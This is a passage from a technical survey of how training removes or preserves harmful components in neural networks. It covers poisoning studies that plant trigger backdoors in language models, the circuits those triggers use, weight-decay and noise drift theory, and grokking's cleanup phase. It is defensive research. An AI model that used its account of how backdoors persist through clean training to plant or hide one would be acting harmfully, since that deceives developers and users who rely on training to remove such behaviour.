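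In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and attack success slowly declined.

Weight decay alone is probably too slow to explain this. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, 3,000 steps shrink a silent weight by 3%, and an effect that depends on silent weights in two layers by 6% (own calculation, with typical settings that may differ from Pythia's). That loss could still matter if the backdoor barely worked. More likely, training on clean text changed weights that the backdoor shared with ordinary processing.

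The decline also depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. If every backdoor lost a fixed share of its strength at each step, the one that faded faster would have stayed weaker. Souly and colleagues had only three such decline curves and made no claim about the cause.

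Their main experiment also provides evidence about persistence. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on data that included poisoned documents, scattered at random, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size. With the standard amount of data for each size, poisoned documents appeared about once every 48 million tokens (word fragments) for the smallest model and about once every billion for the largest (own calculation). If clean text erased backdoors quickly, the largest model should have forgotten much more between poisoned documents, yet its backdoor was just as effective. But large models learn more from each example, which could hide some of the forgetting.

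Studies suggest that the circuits behind such triggers are only partly separate from the rest of the network. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined three models of 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. During pretraining, the developers had planted Latin phrases that switch the output from English to French or German. The researchers copied each attention head's output from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one and measured how far this restored the switch. They then used the same method to find the heads that set the output language when the preceding text is in that language.

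For each model and language, between three and six of the ten most influential heads for the trigger were also among the ten most influential for ordinary text (own calculation from the overlap scores), far more than chance would give. Switching off shared heads impaired German output with and without the trigger. The two larger models did not show this pattern for French, perhaps because they had been trained on so much French that it was a default.

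Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model. Attention heads in the early layers combine the pieces of the trigger, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. For much of the middle of the network, classifiers trained to recognise French can't detect the resulting signal, but disrupting it there stops the switch to French. The last layer then turns the signal into French words, as it does with a signal from ordinary French text. Disrupting the signal also harms the model's other abilities.

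Clean data can still activate part of a backdoor like this. The heads and the last layer that produce French also work on ordinary French text, so they keep receiving gradients that favour producing French. If any part is silent, it is the early part that recognises the trigger. Even there, an attention head cannot switch off as a ReLU unit can, because it always outputs a weighted average of its value vectors. Neither study fine-tuned the models to see which part would change first, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

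## Slow drift along flat directions of the loss

When researchers tried to edit backdoors out of language models, most of the models had a version without the backdoor that had nearly the same loss. Large networks usually have a vast number of versions with equally low loss. Because the training loss cannot determine which of these a network ends up as, the outcome depends on much weaker influences.

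### The set of zero-loss solutions

Suppose a network has D weights and must produce the right number for each of n training examples. Each example puts one condition on the weights. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) explain in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* that if these conditions are independent, the weights that satisfy all of them form a smooth surface with D − n dimensions, possibly in several pieces. A network with a million weights and 50,000 examples would have 950,000 independent directions it could move in without changing its training loss (own arithmetic).

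The gradient of the loss is zero on the surface. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves for squared error that just off the surface, the gradient is almost perpendicular to it. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the surface is at most a constant times the distance from the surface. Gradient descent therefore keeps the network close to the surface but hardly moves it along the surface. Weight decay and the noise of small batches can move it that way, because the loss doesn't oppose them in those directions.

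A harmful component can sit on this surface if it is inactive on the training data, or if other components exactly cancel its effect on that data. A component that raises the training loss is a different case, as in the slow-removal example at the start, where the loss sloped gently and the optimiser's step size determined how long removal took.

### Three weights and one sum

Musat illustrates the drift with a model that has three weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Its only training case is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the loss is (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 3)². The loss is zero on a whole plane of weights, but only (1, 1, 1) gives the correct sum for any three numbers. Musat trained the model with weight decay from four starting points. Each time, the weights moved to the plane and then straight across it to a point near (1, 1, 1), where the sum of squared weights is smallest on the plane.

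The path can be calculated exactly. Musat's penalty is λ times the sum of squared weights, which adds 2λw to the slope for a weight w. Let m be the average of the three weights and d the deviation of one weight from that average. With a learning rate of η, one step changes them as follows:

change in m = −η × [6(m − 1) + 2λm]
change in d = −2ηλd

The loss affects only the average of the weights, because their three deviations from it cancel in the sum. The table shows how the weights change from a starting point of (3, 1, −4), with η and λ both set to 0.01 (own calculation). The last column gives the model's output for 1 + 2 + 5.

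| Step | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Answer to 1 + 1 + 1 | Answer to 1 + 2 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | −4.00 | 0.00 | −15.0 |
| 100 | 3.94 | 1.97 | −2.93 | 2.98 | −6.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 1.82 | −2.28 | 2.99 | −4.3 |
| 5,000 | 2.10 | 1.36 | −0.47 | 2.99 | 2.5 |
| 20,000 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 2.99 | 7.7 |

After 100 steps, the model has practically learned its training case but is still badly wrong on the other sum, because its negative third weight offsets the other two only on the training case. Weight decay takes thousands more steps to remove this imbalance, while the training loss stays almost constant. Halving λ would double the time and bring the final answer to the training case closer to 3. Musat found the same trade-off in a two-weight version with decay coefficients from 0.01 to 0.2.

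Weight decay could in the same way remove both a harmful component and a correction that scales with it and cancels it, even if removing them does not lower the loss.

### The two-phase theorem

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that this two-phase path is general. They treat training as continuous, with time t equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If w stands for all the weights, F for the training loss and λ for the decay coefficient, then

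dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

where ∇F is the gradient. The theorem describes the path as λ approaches zero. In the fast phase, the weights follow the path they would take without decay, which ends at a minimum of F. At times of order 1/λ, they begin to move noticeably along the connected set of minima that contains this point. Measured on a slower clock, s = λt, the movement approaches

dw/ds = −P(w)w

Here P(w) is a projection that keeps only the part of a movement along the set. Weight decay on its own would move the weights straight towards zero, but the loss gradient cancels any part of that movement that leaves the set. The remaining movement reduces the sum of squared weights as steeply as possible while staying on the set. In the three-weight model, P keeps the deviations and discards the average. For a silent component, P discards nothing, so the weights shrink exponentially with the half-life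 already calculated.

The theorem requires only a connected set of local minima, and their loss can be above zero. The loss is the same everywhere on such a set, so this kind of drift cannot explain the slow removal of a component that raises the training loss. In the limit of small λ, the drift also cannot carry a network over a barrier to another set.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The loss must be smooth, with derivatives up to the third that do not change abruptly. This excludes ReLU networks.
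- The path without weight decay must stay bounded. This excludes classifiers that can separate their training classes perfectly, because such a network can always lower the usual classification loss further by scaling up its scores. Its weights then grow without limit and never reach a minimum.
- The minima must form a smooth set without saddle points, and the loss must curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction that leaves the set.

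Musat's results do not cover the usual classification loss either, so neither proof applies directly to the image classifiers in the earlier experiments. The exclusion of perfect separation may matter less for language models, because text is never fully predictable. But the slow phase starts when the model settles at a minimum, and pretraining usually stops well before then.

The assumption that the solutions form a smooth set can fail where a component disappears. Suppose a component contributes a·b to the output, where a is its incoming weight and b its outgoing weight. The solutions form a smooth curve if the correct contribution is 1, but if it is 0, they form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross where both weights are zero. Boursier and colleagues can describe the drift near the smooth parts of such a set, but whether training converges to the crossing points is an open problem.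 Musat proves that for almost every set of training targets, the solutions have no such crossing points, but the only exception in this example is the target 0, for which the component should be removed.

### Experiments with weight decay

Boursier and colleagues tested the theory on small regression problems, including some that the proof does not fully cover. In one, a model had to fill in the missing half of a 20 × 20 table of numbers. The true table was the sum of three simple patterns, each the product of a column and a row of numbers, but the model could use up to ten. Within about 100 steps it fitted the known entries, using large amounts of the surplus patterns. Much later, all but three patterns began to fade, and after about a million steps the model had recovered the true table (step counts calculated from the reported times and learning rate).

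They also trained a network of 100 ReLU units on ten points from a curve made of three ReLUs. A third model, a diagonal linear network, multiplies pairs of weights to decide how much of each input feature to use. They trained it on 12 points with 61 features each, and the correct function used only three of the features. The times below are approximate and use the theorem's time scale.

| Model | λ | 1/λ | Training loss near zero | Simpler solution reached |
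|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table completion | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| ReLU network | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Diagonal linear network | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

All three models improved on unseen data as their weights shrank, even the ReLU network, which violates the smoothness assumption. The simpler solutions took 10 to 100 times 1/λ to appear, so a run only slightly longer than 1/λ may leave much of a surplus component in place.

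Musat tested the predicted direction of the drift more directly, in five small ReLU networks that learned addition modulo 11. He compared how their weights moved over ten steps with the direction that would shrink the weights fastest without changing the loss. The two matched most closely during grokking, when performance on unseen sums was improving.

### Drift driven by noise

Noise can move a network along a set of minima even without weight decay, as in the narrowing valley that illustrated entropic barriers, where the loss at a distance y from the centre line is ½c(x)y². Suppose that at each step, the training target is randomly raised or lowered by δ, a set-up known as label noise. The network then wobbles across the valley, and the average of y² settles at about ηδ²/2. Each step moves the network along the floor by an average of

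−η²δ²c′(x)/4

where c′ is the rate at which the walls steepen (own derivation). One factor of η comes from the length of the step and the other from the size of the wobble. Li, Wang and Arora prove the general version. Over roughly 1/η² steps, label noise moves a network along the minima so as to reduce the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions.

Weight decay takes roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, so the two drifts are about equally fast when λ is close to η. The table ignores constants that depend on the network and the strength of the noise (own calculation).

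| Learning rate η | Decay coefficient λ | Weight decay, 1/(ηλ) steps | Noise, 1/η² steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

In the last two rows, which use the decay coefficient typical of language models, weight decay is far faster than noise. Halving the learning rate doubles the time for weight decay but quadruples it for noise. It slows barrier crossing much more, roughly squaring the waiting time under the exponential escape law.

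The two drifts can be compared exactly in a diagonal linear network whose inputs are all 1 or −1, which Li, Wang and Arora studied. The sum of its curvatures is four times the sum of its squared weights, so label noise acts like weight decay with a coefficient of 2ηδ². At a learning rate η of 0.001 and with δ = 1, this is 0.002, one-fiftieth of the typical weight decay coefficient of 0.1 (own calculation).

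Even this weak effect can remove surplus features if training continues long enough. Suppose only κ of d input features matter. With label noise, the network can find them from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, whereas gradient descent without noise, started from large weights, needs a number proportional to d.

Noise-driven drift stops if the noise disappears, as it does in ordinary SGD when the loss is exactly zero. Batch noise also cannot directly move the weights inside a silent component. Where noise acts, it moves the network towards flatter minima, which removes a harmful component only if that component makes the loss steeper.

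### How Adam changes the speed

Adam's effect on a gentle slope depends on how much the slope varies from batch to batch. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) separates the direction of each step, which follows the sign of the gradient, from its length, which depends on the gradient's relative variance. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) expresses this in a formula for the case where Adam's two running averages have equally long memories:

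step = learning rate × sign(m) / √(1 + σ²/m²)

Here m is the estimated average slope and σ² is the estimated variance. Kingma and Ba call the shortening of noisy steps a form of automatic annealing, because the average slope shrinks relative to the noise as training approaches an optimum.

In the opening example of slow removal, where the slope is 0.01, Adam takes about 1,000 steps without noise and 100,000 with very strong noise. The table fills in the noise levels between these extremes, using the formula with the true average and spread of the slope (own calculation).

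| Spread of the slope, σ | Average step as a share of the learning rate | Steps to removal with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 71% | 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |

With still more noise, Adam would on average be slower than plain gradient descent, which takes about 100,000 steps regardless of the noise. Larger batches help because averaging over 100 times as many examples reduces σ to a tenth. In the bottom row, this would cut the steps from 100,000 to 10,000, although training would process ten times as many examples in total.

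Where the loss is exactly flat, Adam has no slope to rescale. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) analyses how noise moves Adam along a set of minima when there is no weight decay. At learning rate η, Adam takes about 1/η steps to reach the set and about 1/η² to move a substantial distance along it, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its drift therefore slows as the learning rate falls, as SGD's does. The analysis assumes that Adam averages past squared gradients over a longer period as the learning rate falls.

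Adam can drift in a different direction from SGD. Under label noise, SGD reduces the sum of the individual weights' curvatures, whereas Adam reduces the sum of their square roots. Suppose two weights have curvatures of 1 and 1 at one solution, and 2.5 and 0 at another. The curvatures sum to 2 and 2.5, so SGD favours the first solution. Their square roots sum to 2 and about 1.58, so Adam favours the second (own example).

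Li, Wen and Lyu found that Adam recovered a sparse rule from fewer examples than SGD in diagonal linear networks. Adam did not outperform SGD at deep matrix factorisation, where the simple solution consists of a few patterns rather than a few non-zero weights. The choice of optimiser can therefore affect whether drift removes a particular component.

### When drift leaves a harmful part in place

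Without weight decay or noise, a network that reaches a flat set of minima stays at the first point it reaches there. The three-weight model would stop at (4, 2, −3) and output −7 for 1 + 2 + 5 no matter how long training continued.

Weight decay can also favour the harmful part, because it shrinks the weights and a harmful rule may need smaller weights than the correct one. Suppose a model must output 1 and has two inputs, a misleading cue with value 3 and a genuine feature with value 1 (own example). It fits the training data whenever 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. Using only the genuine feature requires weights of (0, 1), whose squares add up to 1, while using only the cue requires (⅓, 0), whose squares add up to 0.11. The smallest sum, 0.1, is at (0.3, 0.1), where the cue supplies 90% of the output. Even a model that started with only the genuine feature would drift there, so more training would strengthen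 the harmful part. Boursier and colleagues stress that their theorem does not by itself imply any improvement on unseen data.

Drift can also end at a solution whose weights are smaller than those of any nearby solution but larger than those of a more distant one. Boursier and colleagues prove only that, for small λ, training ends near a point where no small movement along the set of solutions shrinks the weights, to first order. A solution with smaller weights may lie further along the same set or on a separate piece of it.

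Finally, training may stop too early. In the theorem, time is the sum of the learning rates of all the steps, so the same number of steps covers less time when the learning rate falls. With a peak learning rate of 0.0001, a cosine schedule and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1, a run of 100,000 steps lasts half as long as 1/λ. The shortest time to a simple solution in the three experiments was ten times 1/λ, which would take two million steps with the same settings (own calculation).

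## Grokking's cleanup phase as a measured case of slow removal

In the regression models, weight decay slowly removed surplus weights that had no identifiable function. In one case of grokking, researchers know what the surplus part does. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does modular addition once it has grokked. This let them separate the circuit that calculates answers from the one that had memorised them, and follow both through training.

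### How the network adds

The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU units, and adds two numbers modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient of 1. Every step used all the training pairs, so each epoch was a single step and there was no batch noise.

The general circuit treats numbers as positions on a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. To score a possible answer c to the sum a + b, the network computes

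cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is a whole number called the frequency. The score is highest when c is correct, but one frequency alone barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right one. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The trained network adds up five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed the part of the internal signal that carries these five, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing.

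### Following two circuits through training

Fourier analysis rewrites the network's scores for all the pairs as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues deleted some of the waves and measured the loss that resulted:

- Restricted loss keeps only the waves of the general circuit. It is low when that circuit can do the task alone.
- Excluded loss deletes only those waves and uses only the training pairs. It is low when the memorising circuit can reproduce the training answers alone. A memorised table has no regular pattern, so its waves spread over all frequencies and losing five of them does little damage.

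| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. Four more runs from different random starts went through the same phases. All of them had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

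The model starts to rely less on the memorising circuit well before cleanup. Excluded loss rises throughout circuit formation, so by epoch 9,400 the answers on the training pairs already depend on the general circuit. The remaining memorising circuit raises the loss on unseen pairs, because it has no stored answers for them and only adds noise to the scores. That loss drops once the remnant has shrunk.

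Two working circuits existed side by side, and the output shifted from one to the other with no visible rise in training loss and no batch noise to help. This is relevant to the forum dispute about whether such a switch needs "activation energy".

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) found the same three phases, partly overlapping, in a network that combines rearrangements of five objects. One part of the network's general algorithm appeared around epoch 250. The part that contributes most to the network's answers appeared only around epoch 50,000, and the network began to generalise during the cleanup that followed.

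### Why removal took so long

The two circuits give the same answers on the training pairs, but the general one needs smaller weights. Once the general circuit works, the memorising circuit adds to the weight penalty while barely reducing the training loss, so weight decay shrinks it.

At these settings, a weight that the training data do not use halves in about 693 steps. Cleanup ended 12,600 steps after memorisation did, or about 18 half-lives, enough to shrink an unused weight to three millionths of its original size. The 8,000 steps of circuit formation alone would have reduced it to 0.03% (own calculation), so the memorising circuit clearly did not decay freely.

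While the memorizing circuit was the only source of correct answers, any shrinkage in its weights raised the training loss, and the gradient pushed them back up. This upward push weakened only as the general circuit grew, so most of the delay before the memorizing circuit's removal was the time its replacement took to develop.

The effect of training set size supports this reading. With the same weight decay, networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. The free half-life is the same in all these runs, so it cannot explain the difference. Weaker decay also slowed grokking, as expected if decay both shrinks the memorising circuit and favours the growth of the general one.

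### What was left at the end

Cleanup was incomplete. At the end of training, the loss on unseen pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting every wave outside the general circuit cut that loss by about 70%, to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. In the other four runs, the same deletion cut the loss by 70% to 74% (own calculation from the reported losses).

The harm is tiny in absolute terms, since a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means the network typically gives the right answer a probability of 99.99998%. The deletion lowered the loss on unseen pairs, but Nanda and colleagues do not report what it did to the training loss, so the result is not evidence that gradient descent missed a chance to lower the loss it was minimising.

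These leftovers are unlikely to be weights that were still decaying. Training continued for 26,000 steps after cleanup, or about 37 half-lives, enough to shrink an unused weight by a factor of about 200 billion (own calculation). Something must have sustained the leftovers, possibly the training gradient. The usual classification loss never reaches exactly zero, so a little memorising can still lower it enough to offset weight decay.

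The leftovers may also be a by-product of the general circuit. The circuit has to multiply waves together, and ReLU units can do this only approximately, which creates extra waves. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only the required waves in the output of the ReLU units cut the loss by 77%. This suggests that many of the leftovers come from units that also do useful work. If so, weight decay cannot remove them without also weakening the general circuit.

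Chughtai and colleagues report a similar improvement. When they kept only the two patterns in the output that their algorithm predicts, the loss on unseen examples fell by 70%, although they also state that deleting the rest of the output left the loss unchanged.

### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turned the argument about weight into a theory with testable predictions. In this theory, a circuit is efficient if it produces large output scores from small weights. According to the theory, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn.

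A memorising circuit has to store every training example, so its efficiency should fall as the training set grows. A general circuit handles new examples without changing, so its efficiency should stay the same. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise, and others on so much data that the general circuit produced nearly all of the output. To produce the same output scores, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the general ones did not.

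There is therefore a critical dataset size below which memorising requires a smaller weight norm than generalising. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if it continued training on a small enough part of its data. They observed this and named it "ungrokking". When they varied the size of the smaller dataset, accuracy on unseen pairs switched sharply between high and near zero. The strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on the dataset size at which this switch occurred.

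Weight decay therefore removes whichever circuit needs more weight to reach the same training loss, whether or not it generalises. In the earlier example, a misleading cue needed less weight than the genuine feature. In ungrokking, the generalising circuit needs more weight, so weight decay removes it.

One of Nanda and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the claim that the strength of decay doesn't matter. With addition modulo 53, their networks never generalised at a decay coefficient of 1 but did at 5. They suggest that stronger decay was needed to favour the general circuit because such a small set of pairs is easy to memorise. In Varma and colleagues' theory, stronger decay only speeds up the shift to the general circuit, so the runs with weaker decay would have ended too early. Longer runs at a coefficient of 1 would show which explanation is right.

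### Can the cheaper circuit always take over?

Varma and colleagues also built a simplified model that shows when a less efficient circuit disappears completely. Let G and M be the strengths of the general and memorising circuits' outputs, and let P_G and P_M be the sizes of the weights each needs at strength 1. If κ layers all scale up together, the output grows as the κth power of the weights. The weight penalty is then proportional to

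P_G² · G^(2/κ) + P_M² · M^(2/κ)

if the squared weights of the two circuits add up. The table gives this penalty when the memorising circuit needs weights twice as large and the total output stays fixed at 1, so that the training loss does not change (own calculation).

| Share of output from the general circuit | Penalty, κ = 1 | Penalty, κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.05 | 3.61 | 4.12 |
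| 0.25 | 2.31 | 3.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.68 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With κ = 1, the penalty is lowest when the memorising circuit still supplies a fifth of the output, so part of that circuit would remain however long training lasted. With κ = 4, the general circuit eventually takes over completely, but the penalty first rises slightly. This rise creates a barrier in the sum of the loss and the penalty, even though the training loss is level, so a network with no trace of the general circuit would stay where it is.

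In this example, the general circuit needs to supply only about 6% of the output to get past the barrier. Nanda and colleagues suspect that random starting weights already contain rough fragments of useful circuits, which training then strengthens. If so, that would explain how the general circuit starts, and slow removal in these networks may depend on a replacement being partly present from the beginning.

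Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets slightly larger than their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs, and many others stayed at that level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. A network that seems to have settled on a mixture of circuits may therefore still be changing.

### When memorising is still needed

In these experiments, the general circuit could do everything the memorising circuit did. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) ruled this out by giving some training pairs random wrong answers, which no general rule can predict. In one set of experiments, they trained small networks on half of all pairs, with 35% of the answers corrupted.

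Without weight decay, the networks memorised the wrong answers and still got nearly all unseen pairs right. Different units did the memorising and the generalising. Some units' weights followed regular waves, as in the general circuit, while others' were irregular. Deleting units, starting with the irregular ones, lowered accuracy on the corrupted pairs but left accuracy on unseen pairs high.

With enough weight decay, a network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both training and unseen pairs. It then unlearned the wrong answers in its training data and gave the true sums for those pairs instead, so its training accuracy fell suddenly from 100% to about 65%, the share of training answers that were correct.

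In Nanda and colleagues' network, weight decay removed the memorizing circuit even though that circuit was lowering the training loss. Storing arbitrary answers required weights so large that the weight-decay penalty outweighed the reduction in training loss. A loss gradient that favors a circuit can thus delay the circuit's removal, as it did here, or prevent it only up to a certain strength of weight decay.

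A network can also stop using the memorising units without losing them. Batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each unit, likewise made the networks ignore the wrong answers. But Doshi and colleagues found that the network had kept the irregular units and turned down their output. As with the attention heads that promoted a repeated name, better behaviour alone does not show that the part responsible has gone.

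### Weight-decay regimes and late collapse

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested how the strength of weight decay affects grokking in four-layer transformers trained on half of all pairs for addition modulo 97. Almost none of the networks grokked with a decay coefficient below about 0.016, while about 90% to 100% did with a coefficient between 0.1 and 2. At 10, all the attention heads ended up with identical patterns and the networks failed.

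Within the range that worked, raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.1 to 2 cut the time to grok from 1,090 epochs to 83. Twenty times as much decay made grokking about 13 times as fast, not far from the inverse relationship expected from slow removal. Each of Verma's epochs contains about nine steps, so they are not comparable with Nanda and colleagues' epochs. Measured in steps, Verma's networks took between 1.4 and 2.2 free half-lives to grok, compared with about 14 in Nanda and colleagues' main run (own calculation). Verma's networks were deeper and saw a larger share of the pairs, so the general circuit may have formed sooner.

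The lower threshold may depend on how long training lasts. At a coefficient of 0.016, the free half-life is about 4,700 epochs (own calculation). Verma estimated the threshold from how fast the weights shrink, and this estimate is inversely proportional to the length of the run. For 20,000 epochs it is 0.0124, within the uncertainty of the measured value. But the estimate relies on a constant fitted to a single run, and repeating the fit on five runs gave two thresholds outside the measured range. Still, some networks that seem stuck at memorising may just need more training.

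Verma also describes a formula by Khanh and colleagues (2026) for the delay between memorising and generalising. Under AdamW, the delay is at most proportional to

(1 / (learning rate × decay coefficient)) × log(squared weights after memorising / squared weights after grokking)

In one of Verma's runs, the overall size of the weights was about 55 at the first saved checkpoint and later settled near 28, which makes the logarithm in the formula about 1.3. With Nanda and colleagues' settings and a similar ratio, the formula would give about 1,300 steps (own calculation), far fewer than the 8,000 or more they observed. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the comparison is rough, but it again suggests that shrinking the weights did not take up most of the time.

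Generalising does not always last. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four decay coefficients. Sixteen still generalised at the end:

| Decay coefficient | Networks that still generalised |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 |
| 1 | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 |

In one long run with a weight decay coefficient of 1, accuracy on unseen pairs fell to 46%. Verma compares this to a late collapse that Prakash and Martin reported earlier in 2026 and called "anti-grokking". Five networks per setting are too few to show how the risk of collapse depends on weight decay.

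The cause of the collapse is unclear. Prakash and Martin treat it as a form of overfitting, which would suggest that memorising returns. Verma mainly tracked how similar the attention heads were to one another, which does not show whether a memorising circuit had formed again. Doshi and colleagues saw networks with very strong weight decay generalise and then lose accuracy on both training and unseen pairs, because the weights had shrunk to almost nothing. Whatever the cause, a component that has disappeared by the end of cleanup may return later. Nanda and colleagues' run of 40,000 steps was too short to show a collapse this late, as Verma's long runs lasted over 180,000 steps (own calculation).

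### Is weight decay necessary?

Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without some form of regularisation, a method that discourages overfitting. With weight decay switched off, excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the general circuit never formed. Networks also grokked with dropout, though it seemed to take much longer. They never grokked with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

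Others have seen networks grok without explicit regularisation. Varma and colleagues accept these observations and call their own explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent has a weak preference for efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why weaker decay slows grokking but does not always stop it. Doshi and colleagues report that their networks generalised without explicit regularisation even when many of the training answers were wrong.

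Work since 2025 gives two more reasons to doubt that weight decay is essential. Prieto and colleagues found that rounding errors in the loss caused some of the failures to grok without weight decay, and their networks generalised once they corrected the rounding. Nanda and colleagues' failed runs used the same task, so rounding might have contributed to those failures too. Verma also cites Yıldırım (2026), who forced the attention heads to attend uniformly and reports that networks then generalised without weight decay and without the usual delay.

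Much of this dispute is about whether a network generalises, which is a separate question from whether its memorising circuit disappears. Doshi and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay did well on unseen pairs while keeping their memorising units. With enough weight decay, those units almost entirely disappeared. But even without weight decay, some networks with plenty of training data left part of the corrupted answers unmemorised, and smaller batches, which add noise, strengthened this effect.

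### How far the case carries over

Grokking shows that a network can keep a circuit for thousands of training steps after the circuit is no longer necessary, then lose most of it with no change in the data. The timing could be quite different for a hidden harmful behaviour.

The memorising circuit was active on every training pair and had been essential for fitting them, so it could not be removed until another circuit could replace it. A backdoor that stays inactive on the training data does not help fit that data. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, weight decay would have removed practically all of such a backdoor before cleanup began.

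Language models usually train with much weaker weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the 12,600 steps between memorising and the end of cleanup would become 1.26 million if the whole process slowed in proportion (own calculation). A training run could easily end before a similar circuit disappeared.

A harmful behaviour may also add very little to the weight norm. A memorising circuit needs larger weights with every example it stores, so weight decay penalises it more when the dataset is large. A backdoor stores only one rule, however much other data there is. If a harmful behaviour is active and lowers the training loss, weight decay will replace it only if another circuit can lower the loss as much with smaller weights.

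Grokking also depends on repeating a limited set of examples. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers and drew new examples at every step, its errors on training and unseen examples fell together. The network grokked when they trained it on only 700 examples. A language model that sees most of its text only once is closer to the case with new examples at every step, so it would be less likely to build a large memorising circuit that later needs removing.

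Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter in realistic networks too, but not to produce the same sharp transition. Modular addition has one group of circuits that is quick to learn but inefficient, another that is slow to learn but efficient, and nothing in between. Language modelling uses many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Some surplus circuits could be fading while others are still forming, so there would be no single cleanup phase to show when a particular circuit has gone.

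## Measurements on a trained network that separate the three accounts

A language model may never go through a distinct cleanup phase, so researchers would have to work out from the finished network why a harmful circuit is still there. Once they have found the component and frozen the weights, they can measure the average gradient on the training data, but a value at or near zero is consistent with all three explanations. At a minimum behind a loss barrier, the gradients from different training examples cancel out. In a silent component, the gradients are zero because nothing the component does reaches the output. On a flat stretch where removal is slow, they are zero or very small.

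A small slope is also hard to distinguish from zero. The slow-removal example had a slope of 0.01. If the slope varies between training examples with a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 90,000 examples for an average of 0.01 to be three standard errors from zero (own calculation). Five other measurements are more informative.

### How often the component acts

The simplest test is to switch the component off and compare the outputs with and without it on each training example. Comparing the average loss isn't enough, because a component that helps on some examples and hurts on others can leave the average unchanged. Switching off a silent component changes no output on any training example. If some outputs change, a barrier and slow removal both remain possible explanations.

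Whether a component acts can depend heavily on the input. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 ways to identify inactive attention heads in 14 language models. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy on a multiple-choice exam within 1% of the original. But they chose the heads afresh for each input, so a head that was inactive on one question could be active on the next. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Guo and colleagues on a head in Llama-2-7B. Zeroing that head left the loss on Wikipedia text unchanged but had a different effect on GitHub text.

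The size of a head's output indicated inactivity better than its attention pattern did. But a small output is not zero, and a sample can miss rare activity. A component that is inactive on n random examples may still be active on up to about 3/n of the data (at 95% confidence). For example, a component that is inactive on a million examples could still be active on up to about 3,000 in a dataset of a billion (own calculation). With Adam, even a few active examples can change a component considerably.

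### How the outputs respond to small changes

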